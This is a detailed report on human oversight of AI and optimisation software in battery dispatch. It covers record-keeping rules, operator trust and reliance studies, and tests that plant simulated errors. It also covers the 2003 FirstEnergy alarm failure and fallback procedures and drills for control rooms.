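TOP-001 also requires system operators to have authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring and control equipment. An IT department cannot, for example, take the dispatch display offline for an update during the evening peak without an operator's approval.

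Companies generally must keep evidence of compliance with TOP-001 for the current calendar year and the previous one, but they must keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days, unless the enforcement authority asks for longer. NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-007 also sets a 90-day period for security event logs at many control centres. Disturbance recordings have a separate 20-day period under PRC-028.

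A ninety-day retention period is short for a dispute about a pattern of decisions. The record of an engineer's reason for holding back a battery in January could be gone by May, while the market data remains. Federal market rules require many wholesale sellers to keep the data behind their prices for five years. These periods are the same whether or not the company uses AI.

### Australia: explaining a late rebid

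Australia's National Electricity Rules require a more specific explanation than the European or American rules. Every rebid, or change to an earlier offer, must have a brief, verifiable and specific reason. Under the rules, an offer counts as a statement that the company will not change it unless material conditions change. An algorithm that routinely offered cheap energy and then withdrew it just before delivery could therefore make the company's offers misleading.

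Extra duties apply to a late rebid, which a company makes during a five-minute trading interval or in the 15 minutes before it. The company must make a record at the time, covering:

- the material conditions and circumstances behind the rebid
- the company's reasons for making it
- when the relevant event occurred
- when the company first became aware of it

The rules make no exception for automated bidding. A battery that rebids every five minutes could produce 288 records a day. Writing them by hand at two minutes each would take 9.6 hours, so the bidding software has to write them.

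A useful automatic entry might record that a forecast issued at 17:40:20 raised the expected price for 17:50 from A$80 to A$300 per MWh, and that the software received the forecast at 17:40:35 and moved 20 MW to that interval. An entry reading only "Optimiser update" would not give the regulator enough detail to check the decision.

When software reacts to data, it is harder to define when the company became aware of that data. It is safer to record both when the data reached the software and when a person saw it. If the company recorded only when a trader looked at the screen, it could benefit from the software's instant reactions while claiming to have become aware later. If an operator overrides the algorithm, the entry should give the operator's reason rather than repeat the algorithm's last one.

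The Australian Energy Regulator generally has six years to start proceedings over a breach, so a company would be unwise to delete these records sooner.

### Great Britain: guidance on top of existing duties

In May 2025, Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. In it, Ofgem describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence, and asks companies to match their precautions to the risk. The guidance creates no new legal duties and sets no retention period for dispatch logs.

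Existing duties apply whether a person or a program does the work. If software submits an inflated figure for a battery's available energy, the company is still responsible for it under the Grid Code. Ofgem's approach avoids the EU's argument over how to classify systems, but it leaves operators less certain what an inspector would accept as adequate oversight.

Great Britain has its own version of REMIT, and the EU's 2024 revision does not apply there. A British battery company therefore has no duty under Article 5a to tell regulators that it uses an algorithm to trade in the British market. Financial rules can still apply. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives* describes British requirements for firms that trade these derivatives by algorithm to record their strategies, trading limits, system tests and orders.

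The AI Act also applies to British vendors that sell AI systems in the EU, because it covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Joint advice on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The document is advisory, so a company does not break a rule merely by departing from it.

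The agencies advise companies to understand AI's particular risks, check whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail. They warn that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. A battery site could follow this advice by using a language model to summarise maintenance notes while a conventional controller decides when to disconnect a module.

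The advice on network connections is harder to apply to trading. The agencies prefer arrangements that send data out of the control network without giving an AI system lasting access back in. A forecasting tool can work this way, but an optimiser has to send setpoints back. A site could pass these through a gateway that accepts only a power level and a duration, rejects anything outside the battery's limits, and logs each rejection. An operator at the site should also be able to close the gateway and continue with a stored schedule.

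## Testing whether operators rely on the automation appropriately

The AI Act calls for designs that keep people aware of the risk of automation bias. An engineer who knows about this risk can still approve a bad battery instruction near the end of a shift. To find out how often this happens, a control room has to give its engineers some wrong advice in a simulator and watch what they do. TenneT and a US national laboratory have both studied how grid experts use AI advice, but neither planted errors in it.

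### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a list of battery instructions or leaving the optimiser in control. People over-rely when they follow the automation though it is wrong, and under-rely when they reject it though it is right.

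Relying on automation too much or too little can cause harm. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add that it should also change when the automation's performance changes, and should be specific to particular functions. If an optimiser works well on calm days and badly in storms, an engineer who trusts it equally in both will rely on it too much in a storm. The same engineer might sensibly trust the optimiser's arithmetic but doubt one site's estimate of its stored energy, and a single trust score would not show these differences.

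A questionnaire can measure operators' trust in the automation but not their reliance on it, because trust is only one of the things that determine what people do. Lee and See also list workload, self-confidence and lack of time. An engineer who distrusts a bulk instruction may still send it because the grid needs 500 MW within a minute. Another may trust a tool but not use it because opening it is too much trouble.

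How much people say they rely on an AI system can be only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so the questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. Agreement is itself a poor measure of appropriate reliance, since someone who accepts everything agrees 100% of the time, even when the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

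### Two measures of behaviour

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of measures that require each person to answer twice. The person gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the advice changed anything. In words, the formulas restated in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) are:

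*Relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice ÷ all own errors followed by right advice*

*Relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right answers followed by wrong advice*

Suppose two engineers each answer 40 questions such as "Can this battery sustain 50 MW until seven o'clock?" The software gets 30 right. Each engineer gets 26 right before seeing its advice.

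| First answer and advice | Questions | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer wrong, advice right | 10 | Corrects 8 (80%) | Corrects 4 (40%) |
| Engineer right, advice wrong | 6 | Keeps 3 (50%) | Keeps all 6 (100%) |
| Both right | 20 | 20 right | 20 right |
| Both wrong | 4 | None right | None right |
| Right final answers | 40 | 31 | 30 |

Their final scores are almost the same, and both are close to the 30 the software would score alone. But A gives up right answers too easily, while B ignores a lot of good advice. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference and might give both the same training.

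A common alternative measures how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, without first asking for their own answer. By this measure, A followed right advice in 28 of 30 cases, or 93%. This is higher than 80% because it includes 20 questions A would have answered correctly anyway. The simpler measure also records seven cases of over-reliance, although A had already made the same mistake alone in four of them. In Raees and Papangelis's review, ten studies used the simpler approach and ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues.

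The paired measures have weaknesses too. A's self-reliance score is based on only six questions, so one different answer would move it by 17 percentage points. Answering before seeing the advice may also make people think harder than they would in a control room, where the advice is usually already on the screen.

The kind of errors the software makes also matters. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can learn to recognise systematic errors but not random ones that leave no sign. If all the errors were undetectable, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the software, whichever was more accurate on average. A fair test therefore needs errors that a careful engineer could notice, such as a state-of-charge reading that has not fallen after an hour of discharging.

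### TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions

GridOptions, TenneT's tool for planning around overloaded lines, is one of the first AI tools used in a grid control room. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it, in individual sessions in the control room.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
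|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

To measure task success, the researchers noted whether operators completed each of 11 small steps alone, needed help or failed. Nobody failed a step. Four operators had no difficulty, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often. The score of 90 therefore means that operators could navigate the tool.

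Only three operators rated workload and usability. The researchers chose two who had done very well on the 11 steps, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and one who had done less well. This selection is reasonable for judging the interface, but a workload score of zero probably also means that the tasks were easy. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a busier or more stressful situation might give different results.

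The trust score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool is right. A score of 69.2 could mean too little trust in an excellent tool or too much in a poor one. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, though they were positive about AI's potential to support their work.

The researchers note that no task included poor advice. An operator who accepted every suggestion without checking it could have scored as well as one who checked them all, so the study cannot show whether operators catch errors.

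The three operators who worked freely with the tool used it almost exactly as its designers expected, except that they sometimes did not open the drawing that shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew which actions were needed. Skipping the drawing saves time, but it could also let an unusual switching error pass unnoticed. A follow-up test could plant such an error and check whether operators who skip the drawing miss it.

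TenneT's later work has concentrated on design. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster criticise existing tools, including GridOptions, for offering only one-way assistance. They want operators and AI to refine a plan together, and work out how the requirements change with the time available. Their interaction patterns and guidelines for screens still need to be tested with operators.

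AI4REALNET, the EU project that funded the GridOptions evaluation, has prepared for such tests by developing a framework of 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for electricity, railways and air traffic, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world Network operation*. The framework includes protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience, but the project had not reported operators' results from them by September 2025. Language-model agents that run grid simulations for transmission operators will need similar tests. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents such agents and lists reliability and trust among the open problems.

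### The Pacific Northwest contingency tool

Contingency analysis calculates what would happen if the grid lost any single line, transformer or generator. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a prototype, ACAT, that uses a neural network to recommend ways of preventing the resulting problems. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues tested ACAT with one participant in a replica control room (*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, 2022).

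The participant was a power system engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several utilities. Over three part-days, he trained on a 118-bus test grid and then solved seven scenarios with and without ACAT's recommendations. He always had an operations manual and could ignore the tool.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Completion time | How quickly he applied a solution |
| Action penalty | How much he changed the grid to solve the problem |
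| System penalty | How far the grid remained outside its limits |
| Heart rate variability and a workload questionnaire | Mental effort |
| Trust questionnaire after each trial | Trust in ACAT or in the written procedures |

Unlike a yes-or-no question, a grid problem can have several good solutions, so researchers cannot simply mark one as correct. The two penalties address this difficulty and apply equally well to batteries. If both solutions work, an engineer who meets a shortage by moving 20 MW has disturbed the system less than one who moves 200 MW.

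The participant often disregarded ACAT's recommendations, and said interpreting them took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know them by substation name. It also too often proposed cutting off customers. Operators do this only as a last resort, and the participant solved every scenario without it. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.73 and 2.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

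In one scenario, the loss of a transformer overloaded some lines. The participant first solved it without ACAT, in about 8 minutes and with an action penalty of 369. With ACAT he took about 15 minutes, partly because he ran more checks, but the penalty fell to 182. The researchers conclude that the tool helped him even though he did not trust it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since he had already solved the scenario once. In four of the other scenarios, the action penalty was higher with ACAT.

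In another scenario, with ACAT available, the participant found a complete solution in the study version of the grid. On the simulated live grid, he left out one of the solution's actions because he was confident he did not need it, and some equipment remained outside its limits. Scoring only his plan would have counted this as a success, so a test should score the final command.

Wenskovitch and colleagues describe the operator's behaviour as disuse, or under-reliance. This is only partly convincing, because rejecting advice to cut off customers is the right decision when a less harmful solution exists. To separate under-reliance from good judgement, the researchers would have had to mark each recommendation as good or bad and count how often he accepted or rejected each kind.

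A second paper from the laboratory, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), also has one participant and appears to report the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It attributes the lack of a clear difference in performance partly to the participant's tendency to ignore ACAT, and says that the team planned a larger study with several engineers. Testing with one expert can reveal problems to fix in the tool, such as the inconvenience of bus numbers, but it cannot show how operators in general respond to AI advice.

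### Indirect evidence from process control rooms

Researchers have run larger experiments in simulated process plants. These experiments provide indirect evidence about battery operation, since operators in both settings watch many changing values, respond to alarms and decide whether to follow a recommendation.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 participants running a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended procedures, and another worked without it. The researchers used questionnaires, eye tracking, response times and smartwatch measurements.

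The AI support improved performance and reduced workload, but its effect on situation awareness is less clear. The paper's abstract reports an increase, while its introduction warns of a possible reduction and of over-reliance. Both could be true if the tool helped people understand the problems it identified but led them to look less carefully at everything else. To check this, a test would need to include problems the tool misses.

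Abbas and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. That is encouraging, but someone who blindly follows advice will also make fewer errors and decide faster when the advice is right.

None of these experiments involved people supervising battery dispatch. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, who work for the French transmission operator RTE, come closer to the subject in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), a design proposal that includes no experiment. They mention batteries among the means that operators use to change power flows, and warn that persuasive recommendations could make operators over-reliant and gradually erode their expertise.

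Errors in battery dispatch may be harder to catch than those in a chemical plant. A pressure that rises after a wrong command gives the operator feedback within minutes. If an engineer discharges a battery too far at three o'clock, nothing may look wrong until the evening delivery starts at half past five. Results from process plants could therefore overstate how well battery operators catch errors.

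### Does a choice of options reduce over-reliance?

Viebahn and colleagues argue in their GridOptions evaluation that the tool reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance because it gives operators evidence for and against several options. With a tool that makes a single recommendation, operators can only accept or reject it. The argument is plausible because an engineer who doubts one battery can reject it more easily if they don't have to find a replacement themselves. However, the evaluation did not compare the two kinds of tool.

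Other experiments offer some support. In *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, participants made a high-stakes decision with help from a recommender system. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how much participants were given of the information behind its suggestions. Giving people this information reduced over-reliance and helped them recognise when the advice was untrustworthy. Raees and Papangelis also list second opinions among the methods that have improved reliance, along with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a decision before they can accept the advice.

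The evidence on explanations is less favourable. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in performance between people who received AI advice with explanations and those who received it without. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People made fewer correct overrides when the advice was split into its component parts.

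Extra material can improve one kind of reliance while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares explanations using the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Explanations with examples helped people correct their own errors more than explanations that only listed important features. But people who saw examples were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. The estimated drop was between 1.0% and 24.6%, so its size is very uncertain.

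These studies tested explanations, background information and second opinions, none of which is quite the same as a list of options. A longer list also cannot correct an error that affects every option. If a tool offers three ways to cover an evening shortage, and all of them use a battery whose stored energy the site has overestimated, the engineer can compare their costs carefully and still choose a plan that will fail. A list helps most when its options depend on different data, for example when one uses the battery and another a gas unit.

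The claim about GridOptions therefore remains a hypothesis. A direct test would give engineers the same cases with either one recommendation or three options. Some cases should contain one bad option among good ones, and others an error that affects all three.

### A test protocol for battery dispatch

A control room could run this test in a simulator, with its own engineers, displays and optimiser. It should not plant errors in live dispatch. Before the test, experienced engineers who are not taking part would agree on the acceptable responses in each case and check them by rerunning the optimiser with correct data.

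The planted errors should resemble faults that really occur, and each needs a clue that the engineer could find in the time available.

| Planted case | Clue on the screen | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Advice uses 10 MWh held for frequency response | The commitment appears beside the battery | Lower the command or choose another unit |
| State of charge stays at 40% while the battery discharges | The age of the reading keeps rising | Leave the battery out until the site confirms its charge |
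| Advice relies on an old solar forecast | A newer forecast is on the weather screen | Rerun the optimiser or change the target |
| Advice charges a battery during a shortage | The command is labelled "charging" | Reject it |
| Advice charges a battery at 16:00, before an expected peak | The evening commitment explains the command | Accept it, because the advice is right |

The last case checks whether engineers reject good advice just because it looks odd. Without cases like this, someone could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual.

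The automation's errors in a test should also differ in severity. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a simulated AI gave the best suggestion in five of eight trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers told participants that suggestions could be wrong but gave them no accuracy figure and no feedback after each trial. A battery test could copy this design, with some advice that is slightly too expensive and some that would leave the grid short of energy.

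It should not copy the error rate of three poor suggestions in eight, however, because engineers will quickly learn to check everything. Very rare errors would be more realistic but take too long to test. At 30 seconds per decision, an engineer would need more than eight hours to meet ten errors if 1% of the advice were wrong. At 5%, meeting ten errors would take 200 decisions, or 100 minutes. Even then, engineers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so the results are likely to show them at their best.

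The test needs two sessions because the paired measures are hard to combine with a realistic workload. In one, engineers would answer each of about 40 questions before and after seeing the advice, as in the example with engineers A and B. In the other, they would work through a simulated evening with the advice on screen from the start. This session should include alarms, telephone calls and at least one unexpected event, since Afzal and colleagues found that such events increased operators' mental effort.

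For the simulated evening, one engineer's results might look like this:

| Advice | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 184 | 6 | 190 |
| Wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The engineer overrode 60% of the wrong advice and about 3% of the right advice. Half of the 12 overrides were still mistakes, because right advice was much more common. A control room that counted only overrides could not tell whether the engineer was helping. The researchers should also check what the engineer did instead of following the advice. An engineer who replaces a command that the battery cannot sustain with another that it cannot sustain has noticed a problem but not solved it.

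Detection time runs from the moment the clue appears until the engineer questions the advice, holds the command or changes it. Suppose the engineer detected the six errors after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 18 minutes. The average is five minutes, but this leaves out the four errors that the engineer never noticed. The number of errors caught in time to prevent harm is more informative. If a replacement unit had to start within ten minutes in every case, the engineer caught five out of ten in time.

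The number of participants limits how precise the results can be. If one engineer catches six of ten planted errors, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 30 percentage points. With eight engineers and 80 planted errors in total, it falls to about 11 points, though it is somewhat larger in practice because each person's answers tend to resemble one another. Several control rooms could pool their results if they used the same cases. The participants should be working engineers, since 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review relied on novices.

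A trust questionnaire is still useful at the end of the test. If an engineer missed an error, the answers may help show whether they trusted the software too much, lacked time or never saw the clue. An interview can separate these causes further. As with decision logs, people will answer more honestly if managers do not use the results to rank them.

Managers should decide what counts as a pass before they see any results. They might require engineers to catch every command that makes a large storage fleet charge when it should discharge, or the reverse, but accept that engineers will miss some commands that cost slightly too much. If most engineers miss the same error, the display probably needs to change, or software needs to block that error.

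One session cannot show how reliance develops over months. Engineers may stop looking for errors after a year in which the optimiser was nearly always right, or become suspicious of it after one evening when it performed badly. The control room should therefore repeat the test with new errors, perhaps every six months and after each major change to the optimiser.

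## Keeping operators able to take over

If the dispatch software stops, an engineer has to replace every instruction in a list of 200 instead of correcting a single wrong one. This takes skills that are hardly needed on any other day.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate operators still leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Many of these tasks are rare and difficult, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

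An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new output in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually take over because something has broken, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Operators also need a picture of the current situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer who suddenly takes over from an optimiser doesn't have that time. If a battery has 36 minutes of energy left, spending half an hour catching up would take up most of that time.

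Watching the automation is no easier. According to the vigilance experiments she cites, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

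Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based mainly on process plants and aircraft, and it does not measure how quickly operators' skills fade. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed three fields to see how well society had dealt with the problem. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and written procedures. Both papers broaden the case through reflection and review, but neither shows how many months a dispatch engineer can go without practice.

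Dispatching batteries by hand also takes less physical skill than steadying a chemical process, because it is mostly arithmetic and telephone calls. Engineers probably lose their knowledge of the fleet first. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Engineers who joined NESO after bulk dispatch began in December 2023 may never have instructed batteries one at a time for a whole evening.

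### The alarm failure at FirstEnergy

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm system had failed that afternoon without its operators knowing.

At 14:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's grid energy management system stalled while processing an alarm, and new inputs piled up behind it. The operators did not know it had failed, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Most of the system kept collecting accurate data, so if they had known, they could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly.

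At 14:41 the main server failed and its programs moved to a backup, including the stalled alarm program. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Automatic messages alerted the IT staff to the server failures, but the staff did not tell the operators. By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not check with the control room.

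Meanwhile, people outside the control room kept telephoning:

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility | A line between the two companies had tripped and reconnected |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at its end confirmed the trip |
| From 15:35 | Two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders |
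| 15:36 | MISO, the regional reliability coordinator | One line would be overloaded if another failed; the other had already failed |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew | A tree had caused a fault, but the crew named the wrong line |
| 15:46 | Perry nuclear plant, for the third time | The plant was close to shutting down |

The operators told AEP that they had no alarm and so saw no problem. When the power plants called, the operators suspected a fault on another company's network. By then, three major lines had touched overgrown trees and failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms stopped, an operator told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the delay at more than 90 minutes.

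One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14. Investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it afterwards, which an automatic timestamp would have shown.

Working alarms would have given the operators time to respond, though they would not have kept the trees off the lines. The investigators' modelling indicates that cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept a fourth major line in service.

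The case strongly supports Bainbridge's point about monitoring. It gives weaker support to her point about lost skill, because FirstEnergy's operators had never practised handling emergencies. The company relied on experience gained on the job and gave them no simulator training for emergencies. Poor communication also contributed. Two operators worked across the hall from each other, kept separate handwritten logs, and rarely shared what callers had told them.

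### How often control software fails

NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 significant failures of grid energy management systems in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply. A control room can evidently lose its software for a while without harm if nothing else goes wrong, but FirstEnergy lost its alarms on an afternoon when its lines were failing.

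From 2020 to 2024, software faults were the leading cause of failures, followed by communications and maintenance. In some of the 2024 cases, the software ran at one control centre while the operators worked at another, and the link between them failed. One reason was an expired licence for the secure connection. Outside communications providers were involved in only 13 of the 231 failures that lasted more than 30 minutes, so a second provider would have prevented few of them.

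The 231 failures average about 46 a year, compared with about 93 a year in NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations*, which covers 521 failures reported between October 2013 and April 2019. The two counts may use different thresholds, and reporting is voluntary, so the real improvement could be smaller. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces two new cases, one on a SCADA failover and the other on telecommunications lost through lack of contractor oversight.

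The average failure from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time. For a typical control room, that would mean:

*0.008% × 525,600 minutes in a year = 42 minutes of outage a year*

*77 ÷ 42 = one average outage every 1.8 years*

If four or five engineers take turns at a desk, each would be on duty for an outage about once every eight years. Even if shorter, uncounted failures are several times as common, engineers cannot learn to handle them from experience alone.

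### Counting the telephone calls

Ten power stations of 500 MW and 200 batteries averaging 25 MW can both supply 5,000 MW. Suppose the dispatch software fails and each instruction takes two minutes by telephone, including the time to repeat it back and write it down. One engineer could call all the power stations in 20 minutes but would need 400 minutes to call every battery. A battery that can run for two hours at full power would be empty long before the engineer finished the calls.

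The calls also have to continue. If every unit needs a new instruction each half-hour, the staff required are:

*engineers = units × minutes per call ÷ minutes between instructions*

| Whom the engineers call | Calls each half-hour | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 power stations | 10 | 0.7 |
| All 200 batteries | 200 | 13.3 |
| Only the 15 largest batteries, at 100 MW each | 15 | 1.0 |
| 20 companies that each run 10 batteries | 20 | 1.3 |

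The two-minute figure is an assumption, but halving it would still keep almost seven engineers on the telephone without a break. NESO has also suggested, as one possible explanation for skips, that engineers take longer to dispatch many small units manually than a few large ones. As of January 2026, it had not yet tested this.

Bainbridge argues that if a failure requires more actions than people have time for, some must be automatic and a highly practised operator should do the rest. For batteries, the site controllers can take most of the automatic actions, because they usually keep working when the control room's software fails.

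### A fallback procedure for storage

A control room could use the following procedure when its dispatch software is wrong or missing:

1. **Detect the failure.** Send a test alarm through the alarm program every ten minutes, and have a separate device sound if it does not arrive. Compare the fleet's instructed power with its metered power to catch software that is running but wrong.
2. **Put the batteries in a known state.** Stop sending automatic commands. Each battery finishes its current instruction within its energy limits, then returns to the plan its owner submitted. Frequency response stays on.
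3. **Reduce the number of units.** Choose the largest batteries with the most energy, or give each company a total to divide among its own sites. Leave the other batteries on their plans.
4. **Give instructions by voice.** Give the same details as in an override request. The other person repeats them back, and the engineer confirms them and writes them down.
5. **Restore the automation in steps.** Let the software calculate without sending anything, compare its figures with the sites' own, then hand back one group of batteries before the rest.

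The test alarm has to pass through the same queue as the real ones. At FirstEnergy, a check that the server was running would have passed after 15:08, while the alarms were still frozen. A test alarm every ten minutes would have exposed the failure by about 14:25. Outside calls can provide a further check if the procedure requires the engineer to test the alarms whenever two callers report something that is not on the screen.

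Returning to plan is a sensible default because both sides have a copy of the plan, but the batteries should not all stop at once, as with a lost control link. If 80 batteries are each discharging 25 MW on instruction and their plans have them at zero, they could return to plan in eight groups of ten, five minutes apart. Each group would remove 250 MW, which engineers could ask a few power stations to replace.

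To choose batteries for manual dispatch, engineers need to know how much energy each one has stored. A separate computer could save a list of each battery's stored energy, plan, current instruction and telephone number every five minutes. A battery discharging at 50 MW uses about 4 MWh in five minutes, so the list would be accurate enough to start with. Engineers should ask for the current energy level when they call.

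Calling companies instead of sites saves a lot of work, but it depends on the companies' own software. If a faulty update stops an optimiser that several companies share, the control room will have to rely on the largest sites and on power stations.

Restoration can cause a second failure. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled program from the main one, so a restart should load a clean copy and current data. Engineers should confirm each function themselves before IT staff declare it repaired. The timing of a restart also matters. When the operators finally learned of the alarm failure, they decided against a full restart because the grid was precarious and a restart would have temporarily left them with even fewer tools.

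### Drills and how to score them

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is unrealistic. A battery engineer could dispatch ten units manually for 20 minutes on a quiet afternoon, while the optimiser keeps calculating in the background for comparison. Manual dispatch might cost slightly more than automatic dispatch. Operators would need a simulator to practise a complete outage, because doing so on the live grid would be reckless.

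According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but people need a more realistic one to practise fast reactions, and one that changes over time if the fault shows up only as a trend. Engineers training to operate batteries need a simulator that changes over time, because they have to see stored energy fall while the calls are going on.

Drills should include failures that trigger no alarm. The trainer could freeze the alarms without warning, then phone in clues, including a wrong one like the tree crew's report. Another drill could leave the optimiser running on old data. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of one response per fault. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

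A two-hour drill every three months would be a reasonable start and would take about 0.5% of an engineer's working time. The control room could then adjust the interval based on its own drill results. If crews who have waited six months do as well as those who have waited three, the longer interval is probably safe, although a comparison of only five or six crews will be rough.

Where a test of reliance scores one engineer's response to advice, a drill should score what the whole crew achieves:

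| Measure | Possible standard |
|---|---|
| Time until the crew declares the failure | 10 minutes |
| Time until every battery is in a known state or on a list of exceptions | 45 minutes |
| Wrong instructions that reach a battery | None |
| Errors caught when the other person repeats the instruction | Record them, without a penalty |
| Stored energy of the batteries in use | Known to within 5 percentage points |
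| Time outside the frequency limits | Less than in a rerun with no manual instructions |
| Return to automatic control | No sudden change in the fleet's output |

Speed alone would be a poor measure of a crew's performance. Suppose one crew calls 15 batteries in 25 minutes but tells two 100 MW units to charge when they should discharge, which puts the grid 400 MW off target. A crew that takes 35 minutes and makes no mistakes has done better.

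Marking crews strictly against the written procedure would also be unwise. *The ironies of human factors* argues that variation in how people work is indispensable, and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. If a crew skips a step and leaves the grid in better condition, the trainer should ask why before deducting points, because the procedure may need correcting.

### NESO's Dispatch Strategic Review

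In 2025 NESO commissioned outside consultants to examine whether its control room would be ready for the grid of 2030. They compared schedules with what happened, analysed the control room's processes and shadowed its staff. Their Dispatch Strategic Review made 33 recommendations, which NESO presented in five groups in January 2026.

Several of the review's recommendations concern people. It calls for a human factors audit, a plan for bringing human factors into the control room's work, and a plan for shadowing there. It also recommends defining future roles and adding an "NBE", apparently a national balancing engineer, alongside the battery desk, which NESO's roadmap now describes as covered around the clock. Another item, "Optimised Authorisations", presumably concerns how engineers qualify for particular desks. If more engineers qualified for the battery desk, more could help during an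 outage.

NESO is acting because it believes the number of assets and the volume of data will soon be too much for people to handle without AI tools. The review therefore also recommends more automation, including bulk dispatch by megawatts, repeated instructions and automatic warning flags. NESO expects this to free up operators' time, but the automation will also remove some of the manual work that keeps them in practice, which is the trade-off Bainbridge described.

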